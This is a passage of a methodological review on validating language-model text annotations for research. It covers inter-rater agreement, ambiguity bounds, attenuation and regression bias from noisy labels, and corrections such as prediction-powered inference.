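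They infer that people and models struggle with the same ambiguities. But the texts that divide human raters would overlap somewhat with those that divide models even if people and models understood the concept differently. Most texts in a typical collection plainly have nothing to do with climate security, and any competent rater will say no to them, so disagreements can arise only over the rest. A difficult text would also divide both groups even if it had a definite right answer and so wasn't ambiguous.

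Rewriting a codebook gives better evidence of ambiguity. For the task about an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha between the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students, although two small older models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions. The students had written the new rules and were labelling the same texts again, so other people using that codebook might improve less. The models had only the written rules, so their improvement is stronger evidence that the rewrite helped.

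A new rule can also raise agreement by changing the question annotators answer. If the codebook told everyone to answer no whenever they were unsure, agreement would probably rise, but annotators would miss texts that hint at the concept.

The human benchmark in this study is probably low. Trained coders who had practised together would probably agree more than these students did, so a model that matches the students might not match such a team. Each task also had only 100 texts, so changing a single label can shift alpha a lot for the rare concepts. The comparison also can't detect mistakes that the students and the models share.

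### Putting bounds on ambiguous texts

Some texts remain ambiguous even with a good codebook. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of forcing each one into a category. Let $\hat{Y}_i$ be the label of text $i$, and let $A_i$ be 1 if the text is ambiguous and 0 if it isn't. The share of yeses, $\theta$, then lies between

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-A_i)\,\hat{Y}_i \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[(1-A_i)\,\hat{Y}_i + A_i\big].$$

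The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as no, and the upper bound counts every one as yes. If 120 of 1,000 speeches are ambiguous and 200 of the others are labeled yes, the share labeled yes is between 20% and 32%.

To avoid having a researcher read all 1,000 speeches, the method uses disagreement between models as a first estimate of which are ambiguous and corrects it with a random sample. Suppose the models' disagreement flags 120 speeches. A researcher reads 100 speeches chosen at random and finds three ambiguous ones that were not flagged and one that was flagged wrongly. Each speech in the sample represents ten in the collection, so the corrected number is 120 + 10 × (3 − 1) = 140, and the range becomes 14 percentage points wide.

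The basic method assumes that the labels of the unambiguous texts are correct, although Nakamura and colleagues also describe a version that relaxes this assumption. If 40% of the texts are ambiguous, the range is 40 percentage points wide and may be useless.

They extend the approach from averages to statistics such as correlations, which matters for anyone who uses the answers as a feature. Setting all the ambiguous texts to 0 and then to 1 gives the lowest and highest possible averages, but not the extremes for a correlation. The highest possible correlation with a brain response, for example, comes from giving a 1 to the ambiguous texts with strong responses and a 0 to those with weak ones.

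### Human checks in interpretability research

Researchers who use models to interpret datasets or other models have made similar comparisons on a smaller scale. *Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) introduced LLooM, a tool that uses language models to propose concepts for a collection of texts and then answer a question about every text for each concept. GPT-3.5, now long out of date, gave the answers. Two members of the research team answered four of the questions about 100 political posts each. The table shows Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters.

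| Does the text ... | Two people | Model and first person | Model and second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| advocate for a cause or issue? | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| relate to an event? | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| mention parties' positions or actions? | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| emphasize working towards a just future? | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Lam and colleagues give an overall kappa of 0.64 between the two people, although the four values for that pair average 0.62. They give 0.63 and 0.645 between the model and each person. These overall figures are similar, but agreement varied by question. The model agreed with both people better than they agreed with each other about advocacy, and worse about a just future. Anyone planning to interpret the "just future" feature would need the figures for that question.

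*Policy Maps* (2024) describes a tool that sorts cases for people who write rules for AI behavior. The model agreed with two people slightly less than they agreed with each other. The two people had a kappa of 0.79 on 300 cases, while the model had a kappa of 0.67 with one of them and 0.73 with the other.

More recently, researchers have asked models to judge the components that *sparse autoencoders* find in a language model's internal activity. There are many of these components, called latents, and each is active on only a small share of texts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested whether a latent has a recognizable meaning by showing a rater five short texts, four of which activate the latent, and asking which one does not. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Across 56 latents, human accuracy averaged 65%, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's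 accuracy on each latent correlated with human accuracy at about 0.85.

The human benchmark came from a smaller set of 40 latents, on which two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and at 0.86 and 0.69 with Claude's. Each person saw three to five puzzles per latent, so one wrong choice could change a latent's score by 20 to 33 percentage points. Treating the latents as a random sample gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.77 to 0.93 for the 0.87 correlation and 0.48 to 0.82 for the 0.69 correlation. The correlations also measure whether raters found the same latents easy, not whether they gave the same answers. Two raters who each solved three of five puzzles for a latent would get the same score even if they failed on different ones.

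In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three people do the same work as their models. For each of 30 latents, a person looked at texts that activate it, wrote a description, and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate it. On average, 97.3% of a person's predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini. Each person's resulting scores for the latents correlated with the model's, at 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86.

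The average score for latents of this kind was about 0.92, so around 8% of predictions were wrong. If the people were about as accurate as the model, a 97.3% match implies that they and the model made most of their errors on the same texts. That is plausible if the latents sometimes respond to things that no short description would cover. Jin and colleagues don't report how often the three people agreed with each other, though they could have calculated this from the existing data because all three worked on the same 30 latents.

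A study with only one human rater can't measure how well people agree with each other, so it has no human benchmark for the models. *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) used language models to judge whether short descriptions of the components of CLIP, a model that links images to text, fitted concept labels such as "Animals" or "Locations". One of the researchers then judged 100 of the descriptions and agreed with the models at kappas of 0.81 to 0.83. Those values are high, but a second person might have agreed with the first at 0.95, or at 0.70. The models accepted "Image with leopard print patterns" as an example of "Animals", for instance, and a second person might well have disagreed.

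In four of these five projects, the human raters were members of the research team. They knew what the concepts were supposed to mean, so they probably agreed with one another more than outsiders would. Some may also have hoped the model would do well.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues proposed the *alternative annotator test* in 2025 to help researchers decide whether a model could replace a human annotator. The test requires at least three people who have labelled the same items.

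1. Set one person aside.
2. For each item, see whether the model's answer or that person's answer is closer to the answers of the remaining people, or whether they tie.
3. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share falls short of the person's by less than an allowance, $\varepsilon$.
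5. Repeat for each person. The *winning rate*, $\omega$, is the share of people against whom the model passes. The model passes the whole test if $\omega$ is at least 0.5.

The allowance reflects the time and money that a model saves, so researchers make it larger when the human annotators are more expensive. It means that a model can pass while being slightly worse than the people it would replace. Suppose the allowance $\varepsilon$ is 0.15 and, over 100 texts, the model is closer on 10, the person is closer on 12, and they tie on 78. The model does at least as well on 88% of texts and the person on 90%. The gap is 2 points with a standard error of about 4.7, which is clearly below 15 points, so the model passes against this person.

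Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) applied the test to GPT-4o mini in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. Raters read a description of a feature inside a language model and had to pick which of three sets of texts matched it. The language model had produced one set while the researchers amplified that feature, and the other two while they amplified unrelated features. Three graduate students did this for 100 features. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.15, the winning rate was 1 and the p-value was 0.03, so GPT-4o mini passed against all three students.

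Gur-Arieh and colleagues knew which set came from each feature, so they could also compare the raters' choices with the correct ones. They report that the model outperformed the students. Most annotation tasks have no answer key, and without one, a model scores better on the test when it makes the same mistakes as people.

A useless model can also pass the basic form of the test when yes is rare. Suppose that 5 of 100 texts mention a volcano, that three people label all of them correctly, and that a model always answers no. Each person is closer than the model on 5 texts and ties with it on 95. The gap is 5 points with a standard error of about 2.2, so the model passes against all three people and gets a winning rate of 1, even though its positive agreement with each of them is 0. The students' task did not have this problem, because it had three options and one was always correct. For a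 question set, a researcher should report the test alongside kappa or positive agreement for each question.

### The human ceiling

Model ratings are sometimes compared with the average of many people's ratings. Psychologists, for example, ask groups to rate words for qualities such as familiarity and publish the average for each word. These averages still contain some noise, which limits how closely any model can match them.

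Researchers can estimate this limit by splitting the human raters into halves, just as split-prompt reliability splits the wordings. Suppose that 20 people rate each word and that the averages of the two halves correlate at 0.80. By the Spearman–Brown correction, the average of all 20 has a reliability $R$ of 2 × 0.80 / 1.80 = 0.89. The *human ceiling*, which is the highest correlation that a noise-free rater could be expected to reach with that average, is √R, or 0.94.

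Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the same figures gives a reliability of 0.286 for a single person's ratings. One new person would therefore correlate with the group's average at about √(0.286 × 0.889) = 0.50, and the average of 20 new people would correlate with it at 0.89. A model that reached 0.80 would track the group's average much better than a typical individual would, but not as well as a second group of 20.

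*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* recommends comparing a model's correlation with human ratings to the correlation between separate sets of human ratings. It notes that models have sometimes matched the human average better than individual people do, which is less surprising given that an individual's ratings contain noise that averaging mostly removes. In the paper's case study, a model's familiarity ratings for English words correlated with human ratings at 0.8, and at 0.9 after the researchers trained the model further on some of the human data.

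Published ratings may also have been in a model's training data, in which case a high correlation partly reflects memorization. The guide therefore advises collecting new human ratings for the check. It also warns that a good overall correlation can hide a systematic mistake. For example, GPT-4 consistently overrated the similarity of words with opposite meanings.

The ceiling also applies to yes/no questions when models are judged against the share of people who say yes to each text. A model that correlates at 0.60 with that share has little room to improve if the ceiling is 0.65, and a lot if it is 0.95.

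### When the question is vague

When two raters disagree about a text, one of them may be wrong. In the LLooM study, a politician's post promised to get more resources for Head Start. One annotator knew that Head Start is a government program for preschool children from poor families and counted the post as advocacy, but GPT-3.5 did not count it. Lam and colleagues suggest that the model may have lacked this background knowledge, in which case adding a sentence about the program to the prompt could have changed its answer.

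Other disagreements come from different cutoffs. Two people and a model might all rank 100 posts in the same order, from the clearest advocacy to the least clear, but the first person labels the top 20 as advocacy, the model the top 30 and the second person the top 40. Kappa is then 0.55 between the two people, 0.74 between the model and the first person, and 0.78 between the model and the second. The model agrees with each person more than they agree with each other only because its cutoff lies between theirs.

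The actual kappas for the advocacy question were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.78. Lam and colleagues traced many of the model's extra yeses to a different threshold, though the kappas don't prove that the raters differed only in their cutoffs. One of these yeses was for a post that credited Pennsylvania Democrats who had organized, donated and voted, which implies support for a cause but doesn't ask anyone to do anything. The scoring made such differences more likely to matter. Raters chose from five options between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree", and only "strongly agree" counted as yes, so two raters who chose adjacent options could be counted as disagreeing.

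When two raters use different cutoffs, the same one says yes in nearly all their disagreements, which researchers can see in the four counts for a question. Researchers can also ask for ratings instead of yes/no answers. If the ratings correlate strongly but the yes/no answers agree poorly, the raters differ mainly in their cutoffs. A clearer instruction may then fix the problem, or the researcher can change the threshold at which the model's probability counts as a yes.

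There may also be no fact about whether a concept applies to a text. Suppose a text describes someone crying while packing up a childhood home that the family has sold. Two careful readers could agree about everything it describes, know how people use the word "grief", and still disagree about whether the text is about grief. Philosophers dispute whether vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover or no exact boundaries at all. In either case, neither the text nor repeating the question would show which reader was wrong.

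One approach is to avoid borderline cases. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built detectors for concepts such as ambition and envy inside language models. GPT-4o wrote pairs of short texts to train the detectors, one meant to show the concept and one meant to lack it, and then labelled every text. The researchers revised the labelling instructions until GPT-4o matched human labels more than 90% of the time on at least 360 examples, and kept only the pairs whose two texts got opposite labels.

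Texts written to show or lack a concept are probably clearer than ordinary texts, so accuracy on them may overstate accuracy on ordinary ones. Some unclear cases may still be in the finished dataset. In one pair, a character who aims to "reach a million followers this year" is meant to show ambition and one who says "I need the followers to see this" is not, but a reader could reasonably see some ambition in both.

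Researchers can also keep the borderline texts and record the share of raters who say yes. A text that divides careful readers then gets a value near 0.5 instead of an arbitrary 0 or 1. Averaging over several models and prompt wordings can estimate that share, but if the models all have the same cutoff, the average will be near 0 or 1 even for a text that splits people evenly. To check for this, researchers need several people to label each text in a sample that includes borderline ones, because one person's answer can't show whether people disagree.

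## What unreliable answers do to an interpretive claim

People usually want to relate the answers to a question to some outcome, such as the response of a brain region or the party of a speaker. With a single question, random errors in the answers make this relationship look weaker. With several questions, random errors can lead researchers to attribute one question's relationship with the outcome to another question. Errors that depend on the outcome can make a relationship appear where there is none.

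### How noise weakens a correlation

Let $X$ be a question-answer feature and $Y$ the outcome. Each is the sum of a stable part and an error, so $X = T + E$ and $Y = U + F$. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts, they add nothing to the covariance, and $\operatorname{cov}(X,Y) = \operatorname{cov}(T,U)$. But they do add to the variances. Since reliability is the stable share of the variance, $\operatorname{Var}(X)$ equals $\operatorname{Var}(T)/r_X$ and $\operatorname{Var}(Y)$ equals $\operatorname{Var}(U)/r_Y$, where $r_X$ and $r_Y$ are the reliabilities. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the same formula as for the correlation between two raters:

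$$\operatorname{corr}(X,Y) = \operatorname{corr}(T,U)\,\sqrt{r_X\, r_Y}.$$

Statisticians call this weakening *attenuation*. Suppose a concept's true correlation with a brain region's response is 0.40, the scanner measures the response perfectly, and the feature has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation is then 0.40 × √0.5 = 0.28, and detecting it takes about twice as many items. If the scanner's measurements also have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation falls to 0.20.

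The formula also works for yes/no answers, even though their errors aren't normally distributed. The stable part is the model's probability of saying yes, so the error for each item averages zero over many runs. If each run is a fresh draw, independent of the outcome, the error is also uncorrelated with the outcome. In the earlier example, a model's reliability fell from 0.67 to 0.23 when fewer passages mentioned a place. A true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.33 at the higher reliability and 0.19 at the lower.

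If the model repeats its errors, the formula underestimates the attenuation. The rule that searched for the word "grief" gives the same answers every time, so the formula predicts no attenuation. But the rule's answers correlated with the truth at only 0.43. If its mistakes are unrelated to the outcome, a true correlation of 0.40 between grief and the outcome appears as 0.17.

Researchers can correct for attenuation by dividing the observed correlation by √(r_X r_Y), but the result depends on which errors the reliability coefficient includes. In the earlier example with several models and wordings, one answer had a reliability of 0.80 across runs and 0.50 when the model and wording also changed. An observed correlation of 0.28 becomes 0.31 with a reliability of 0.80 and 0.40 with a reliability of 0.50. Uncertainty in the coefficient also makes the corrected correlation uncertain. If the reliability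 could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the corrected correlation could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.51, before allowing for uncertainty in the 0.28 itself.

Attenuation can change which concept seems most important. A question with a true correlation of 0.40 and a reliability of 0.5 shows a correlation of 0.28, while one with a true correlation of 0.35 and a reliability of 0.9 shows 0.33. Noise in the brain recording can't cause this reversal, because it weakens every question's correlation with a given region by the same factor. But it can distort comparisons between regions if the scanner records some more cleanly than others, because a map of one question's correlations then partly reflects recording quality.

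### When noise favors the wrong question

A regression is supposed to separate concepts that tend to occur together. Suppose a brain region's response depends entirely on how much a passage describes a physical setting. Passages that describe settings also tend to describe travel, with a correlation of 0.8. The model's answers contain only random errors, but their reliability is 0.9 for travel and only 0.4 for setting, perhaps because it's unclear what counts as a setting.

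The attenuation formula gives the three correlations that the researcher will observe:

- between the setting answers and the response, √0.4 = 0.632
- between the travel answers and the response, 0.8 × √0.9 = 0.759
- between the two sets of answers, 0.8 × √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.48

For two standardized features, with correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the outcome and $r_{12}$ with each other, the regression weights are

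$$w_1 = \frac{r_1 - r_{12}\,r_2}{1-r_{12}^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{r_2 - r_{12}\,r_1}{1-r_{12}^2}.$$

The setting question gets a weight of (0.632 − 0.48 × 0.759) / 0.770 = 0.35 and the travel question gets (0.759 − 0.48 × 0.632) / 0.770 = 0.59. With perfect answers, the weights would be 1 and 0. The travel question gets the larger weight because noise has removed information about settings from the setting answers, and the travel answers still carry some of it.

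A larger sample makes this worse. The gap between the two weights is about two standard errors with 100 items, so a cautious researcher might not make much of it, but it is more than 20 standard errors with 10,000 items. The regression's predictions correlate with the response at 0.82 despite the misleading weights. A method that drops features can also remove the wrong one. As its penalty loosens, elastic net, which Benara and colleagues used to shorten their question set, first includes the feature with the highest correlation with the outcome. Here that is the travel question, so a strong enough penalty would leave out the setting question.

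Psychologists have the same problem when they "control for" something they measure badly. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. In simulated data for 120 days, sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, as it should. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a correlation of 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 simulations, ice cream sales appeared to be linked to deaths independently of heat.

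They found that such false results are most common when reliability is moderate, typically between 0.3 and 0.7. When answers are nearly pure noise, the regression detects no effect, and when they are nearly perfect, it attributes the effect to the right variable. Even a reliability of 0.8 can be too low in a large study. With 30,000 observations and true correlations of 0.2, the false positive rate was 25% instead of the intended 5%.

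Noise can also make one concept look like two. Suppose two questions measure the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.8, and that thing correlates with the outcome at 0.5. A regression on both questions gives each a weight of about 0.25. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 300 observations, both weights will be statistically significant more than 65% of the time. Benara and colleagues' final set includes two near-identical questions, one about "mentioning" a location and one about "referencing" it. A researcher might conclude that a brain region responds separately to each, when the second question only recovers some of the information that noise removed from the first.

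The most direct remedy is to make the answers to the weak question more reliable. If their errors are independent, averaging six answers to the setting question raises its reliability from 0.4 to 0.8, and the weights become 0.70 for setting and 0.28 for travel. Setting now correctly has the larger weight, although the weight for travel is still too high.

Researchers can also build the reliabilities into the analysis. Correcting the three correlations for attenuation gives 1, 0.8 and 0.8, and the weights are then exactly 1 and 0. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which do this as part of the fitting. They reanalyzed data on 604 people who had taken two personality tests that both measure extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. The two measures of each trait often seemed to predict behavior independently in ordinary regressions, but almost never did in the structural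 models.

This remedy needs good estimates of reliability. If the researcher assumes the setting question has a reliability of 0.5 when it is really 0.4, the corrected weights are 0.66 and 0.33. When there is only one measure of each concept, Westfall and Yarkoni suggest repeating the analysis with a range of assumed reliabilities to see whether the conclusion changes. For a model's answers, asking each question several times and in different wordings can narrow that range.

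### Errors that depend on the outcome

All of these calculations assume that the errors are unrelated to the outcome. If they are related, even accurate and perfectly repeatable answers can produce an apparent effect where none exists.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 passages mention a place and 100 are vivid. The two properties are unrelated, so 20 passages have both. A brain region's response is 1 to vivid passages and 0 to the rest, whether or not they mention a place. The model correctly labels all 200 place passages as mentioning a place, but it also gives that label to 50 vivid passages that don't mention one. Its accuracy is 95%, and its labels are the same on every run.

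Of the 250 passages the model answered yes for, 70 are vivid, so the average response to them is 0.28. Of the other 750, 30 are vivid, and the average response is 0.04. The answers therefore correlate with the response at 0.35, although the true correlation is 0. This can happen even though the model had no access to the brain recordings, as long as its mistakes correlate with something that also affects the response.

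Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, set out the general result for linear regression. For a single feature used as a predictor, it amounts to

$$b_{\text{fitted}} = \lambda\, b_{\text{true}} + c.$$

For yes/no answers, $\lambda$ is the share of yeses that are correct minus the share of noes that are wrong, and it shrinks the true effect. The concept leaves part of the outcome unexplained, and the second term, $c$, is the slope from regressing that part on the model's answers. It is 0 when the model's errors are unrelated to the unexplained part. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.8 but the true effect is 0, so the whole fitted effect of 0.28 − 0.04 = 0.24 comes from $c$.

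The result is simpler when the model's answers are the outcome, as when a researcher asks whether one party talks about immigration more than another. The estimated difference between the parties is the true difference plus the difference in the model's average error. Suppose that 20% of each party's 1,000 speeches are about immigration, and that the model mislabels 100 of one party's speeches about border trade as being about immigration. Accuracy is again 95%, but that party now appears to discuss immigration in 30% of its speeches, a gap of about five standard errors.

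For yes/no answers, Camuffo and colleagues slightly overstate the risk when they warn that even a model with 95% accuracy can cause arbitrary bias. With two groups of equal size, errors on 5% of texts can shift the difference between the groups' shares of "yes" answers by at most 10 percentage points. But if one group supplies only 5% of the texts, every answer about that group could be wrong.

Repeating the question doesn't solve this problem. The answers to a second wording can be used as an *instrument*, so that the estimated effect depends only on the variation the two wordings share. This removes errors that are independent between the wordings. But if the model answers yes to both wordings for the same 50 vivid passages, the estimate stays at 0.24. Ludwig and colleagues consider independent errors implausible, both across prompts for one model and across models trained on overlapping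 text.

### Noisy labels in concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models, which are built for interpretation, provide direct evidence of what bad labels do to a model's weights. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts whether an image has certain named properties, such as a grey back, and then uses only those predictions to decide what the image shows. People read its weights much as neuroscientists read the weights on question-answer features. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) reversed a random share of the yes/no labels for 112 concepts in photographs of 200 bird species, then trained such models on the data.

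The last column of the table gives the accuracy when the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its correct value at test time, so any remaining mistakes come from the weights.

| Labels reversed | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy, correct concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
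| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Most of the damage doesn't show up in concept accuracy, which fell by only 11 points while species accuracy collapsed. The weights held up better than the concept predictions until the noise became extreme. For one species, Le Conte's sparrow, the five most important concepts stayed in roughly the same order when 20% of labels were reversed. At 40%, the weights of those five shrank and irrelevant concepts gained large weights.

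About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average, and for 189 of the 200 species, the five most important concepts were all in this group. Park and colleagues suggest that rare but informative concepts are affected most, which is consistent with the effect of base rates. If 20% of labels are reversed, only 17% of the "yes" labels are correct for a property that occurs in 5% of images, compared with 80% for a property that occurs in half of them.

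These errors were mostly random, while a language model's errors usually follow a pattern. Park and colleagues also reversed labels within groups of related concepts, such as wing colors, and found similar or slightly larger losses.

In a separate test, Park and colleagues had ChatGPT supply the concept labels. They report that its labels agreed with the human ones only 21.8% of the time, and that species accuracy with ChatGPT's labels was 68.5%, compared with 74.3%. The 21.8% is easy to misread because ChatGPT labelled each species once, from its name and the list of concepts, without seeing the photographs. They also don't define the measure, which they call "annotation similarity".

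The 21.8% figure is unlikely to be raw agreement on yes/no labels. Random answers would match people's labels about half the time, and reversing every answer would turn 21.8% agreement into 78.2%. Labels that bad would also probably have lowered species accuracy by more than 5.8 points, since reversing 10% of labels at random lowered it by 16.6. The figure may measure overlap among the yes labels. If people and ChatGPT each marked 20 of the 112 concepts for a species and had 7 in common, the overlap would be 7 out of 33, or 21%, but raw agreement would be 77%. So the figure can't support a claim that language models get four out of five labels wrong.

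The species accuracy of 68.5% doesn't show that ChatGPT's labels were right, either. ChatGPT gave each species a single set of concept labels, so those sets could distinguish the species even if the labels for some concepts were wrong. A concept bottleneck model trained on such labels can classify birds fairly well and still give misleading explanations.

In *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Li and Huai (2026) object that researchers usually treat model-generated concept labels as certain. They use a calibration set to choose how confident an image detector must be before a concept counts as present. Their method guarantees that the selected concepts meet targets for distinguishing the class, covering its features and avoiding repetition. It does not guarantee that a selected concept is actually in the image, because the calibration images have class labels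 but no human concept labels.

### How often conclusions change

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often errors in model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They turned 37 annotation tasks with human labels, taken from 21 datasets, into 250 yes/no tasks. Across these tasks, they tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether the share of yes labels differed between two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. They ran each test once with the human labels and again with labels from 18 models, using five to seven prompts per task at temperature zero.

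A conclusion counted as wrong if only the model labels showed a significant difference (a false effect), only the human labels did (a missed effect), or both did but in opposite directions (a reversed effect).

| Source of labels | False effects | Missed effects | Reversed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% |
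| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The first column shows shares of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the other two show shares of those for which they did. Baumann and colleagues give the two kinds of hypothesis equal weight, which makes the overall error rate 31% for GPT-4o and 50% for Llama 3.2 1B.

Of these results, the false effect rate of 26% most clearly suggests that the models often made different mistakes on the two groups of texts. Random errors weaken real differences, so they mainly cause missed effects, as the last row shows. They would rarely make a difference significant when it was not significant with the human labels. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant effect in the right direction, the size of that effect was off by 40% on average.

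The 31% includes some disagreements that matter little. A result with p = 0.04 under one set of labels and p = 0.06 under the other counts as a wrong conclusion, though the two estimates may be almost the same. Error rates were highest near the 0.05 threshold, where they approached 70%, but they remained substantial far from the threshold. The models are also old. But Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which made the labeling easier than it would be in most collections.

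Better labels led to fewer wrong conclusions, but high accuracy didn't reliably prevent them. On one essay task, some labels averaged an F1 of 93% across the categories and still gave the wrong conclusion for half the hypotheses. Neither high agreement between people nor passing the alternative annotator test predicted a low rate of wrong conclusions. Both compare raters text by text, so they can't show whether the remaining labeling errors fall evenly across the groups.

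Baumann and colleagues also asked what a researcher could get by trying different models and prompts and reporting only one combination. At least one combination produced a false effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it for 98.1% of the hypotheses, and at least one reversed it for 68.3%. These figures make the labels look worse than they are, because each task had at least 90 combinations. Ninety independent tests with a 5% false positive rate would give at least one false effect 99% of the time. With only the seven best models, the figure for false effects fell to about 70% and the figure for hidden effects to about 68%. These risks are still a good reason to choose the model and prompts in advance, or to report the results for all of them.

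They conclude that prompt engineering explains less than 1% of the variation in errors. That figure covers only whether a prompt included examples and how detailed it was, not the effect of rewording it. The whole statistical model explained 15% of the variation.

Ludwig and colleagues found similar instability with somewhat newer models. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, each use nine prompts to label financial headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news for a company. They then used the labels to explain the company's stock returns over the following days. The estimated relationship between the labels and the returns changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on the model and prompt.

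In Baumann and colleagues' tests, the labels were the outcome, while a question-answer feature is usually a predictor. For one yes/no question and two groups, a test of association gives the same result whichever variable is the outcome. With 29 questions in one regression, errors in the answers can also cause one question's association with the outcome to be attributed to another question. Their tests didn't measure this.

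### Correcting the answers with human labels

If a model labels all the texts and people label a random sample of them, a researcher can use the human labels to estimate how the model's errors affect a result and correct for them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to get valid confidence intervals this way for averages, regression coefficients and other quantities, without assuming anything about how the model works.

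For the share of texts with a yes, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{C}_i}_{\text{model, all texts}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (C_j - \hat{C}_j)}_{\text{human minus model, sample}},$$

where $\hat{C}$ is the model's label and $C$ is the human one. Suppose a model says yes to 30% of 10,000 speeches. People label another 500, and among these the model has 9% false yeses and 1% false noes. The correction is −8 points, so the estimate is 22%. Its standard error is 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 points for the 500 human labels alone. The model labels have made the 500 human labels worth about 820.

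A researcher who treated the 10,000 model labels as human ones would have reported 30% with a standard error of 0.5 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that making the same mistake when planning a study leads researchers to collect too few human labels.

The same idea works when the labels are predictors, since a linear regression depends on the data only through averages. For the 1,000 passages with the false effect of vividness, the model's yes rate is 0.25, the average response is 0.10, and the average product of label and response is 0.07, so the covariance is 0.07 − 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.045. In a random sample labeled by humans, the 50 false yeses would make up about 5% of the passages, all with a response of 1. Correcting for them lowers the yes rate and the average product by 0.05 each, so the covariance becomes 0.02 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 0 and the false effect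 disappears.

However, human labels alone would be more precise in this case. With a sample of 200, the corrected covariance has a standard error of about 0.014, compared with about 0.008 for human labels alone, because the model's few errors all fall on passages with strong responses. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness of the original method by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the model according to how useful its labels are.

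*Design-based supervised learning*, or DSL, allows some texts to have a higher chance of entering the human sample than others. If text $i$ has a probability $\pi_i$ of selection, DSL replaces its label with

$$\tilde{C}_i = \hat{C}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(C_i - \hat{C}_i),$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise. If a text had a 1 in 20 chance of selection and the model wrongly said yes, its new label is 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19. That makes no sense as a label for one text, but it stands in for the mistakes on similar texts that nobody checked, so averages come out right. The lecture slides *LLMs for Social Science* note that DSL also works when the labels are predictors.

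Studies disagree about how much model labels add to a small set of human labels. Ludwig and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 descriptions of bills from the US Congress and used the human topic labels for only 250 of them. They regressed the model's labels on facts about each bill, such as its sponsor's party, then used the 250 human labels to estimate the bias in the results and subtracted it. (Their printed formula has a plus sign, but the derivation requires subtraction.) The uncorrected estimates were often badly biased. The corrected estimates were close to unbiased, and for every combination of topic, model and prompt, their average squared error was lower than that of estimates from the 250 human labels alone.

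Baumann and colleagues found the same kind of method less useful. When they mixed human and model labels without a correction, the rate of false effects remained at 30% to 38%. DSL lowered the rate, and a related method called confidence-driven inference brought it down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the rate of missed real effects was up to 60 percentage points higher with these methods than with the uncorrected mixture. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall error rate was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model.

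The results may differ partly because Ludwig and colleagues measured the distance from the right value, while Baumann and colleagues checked whether a result was statistically significant. In some of Baumann and colleagues' tasks, the human-labeled sample also covered up to 70% of the texts, so the model labels could add little. Model labels should help most when the collection is much larger than the human-labeled sample and the model is fairly accurate, as with the bills.

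The correction requires every text to have a known, nonzero chance of being selected for the sample, so the researcher can't label only the clear cases or only those that were hard for the model. The sample must also contain enough texts for which the correct answer is yes. At a base rate of 1%, a sample of 250 texts would include only two or three, too few to estimate the model's error rate on them.

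The model's labels must also be independent of the human sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses this condition, which is easy to violate. If a researcher rewrites the prompt until the model does well on the 250 labelled texts, the model will make errors less often on those texts than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. Ludwig and colleagues suggest using the same human sample to choose a prompt and to correct the result. This probably does little harm when there are only a few prompts to choose from, but separate samples are safer.

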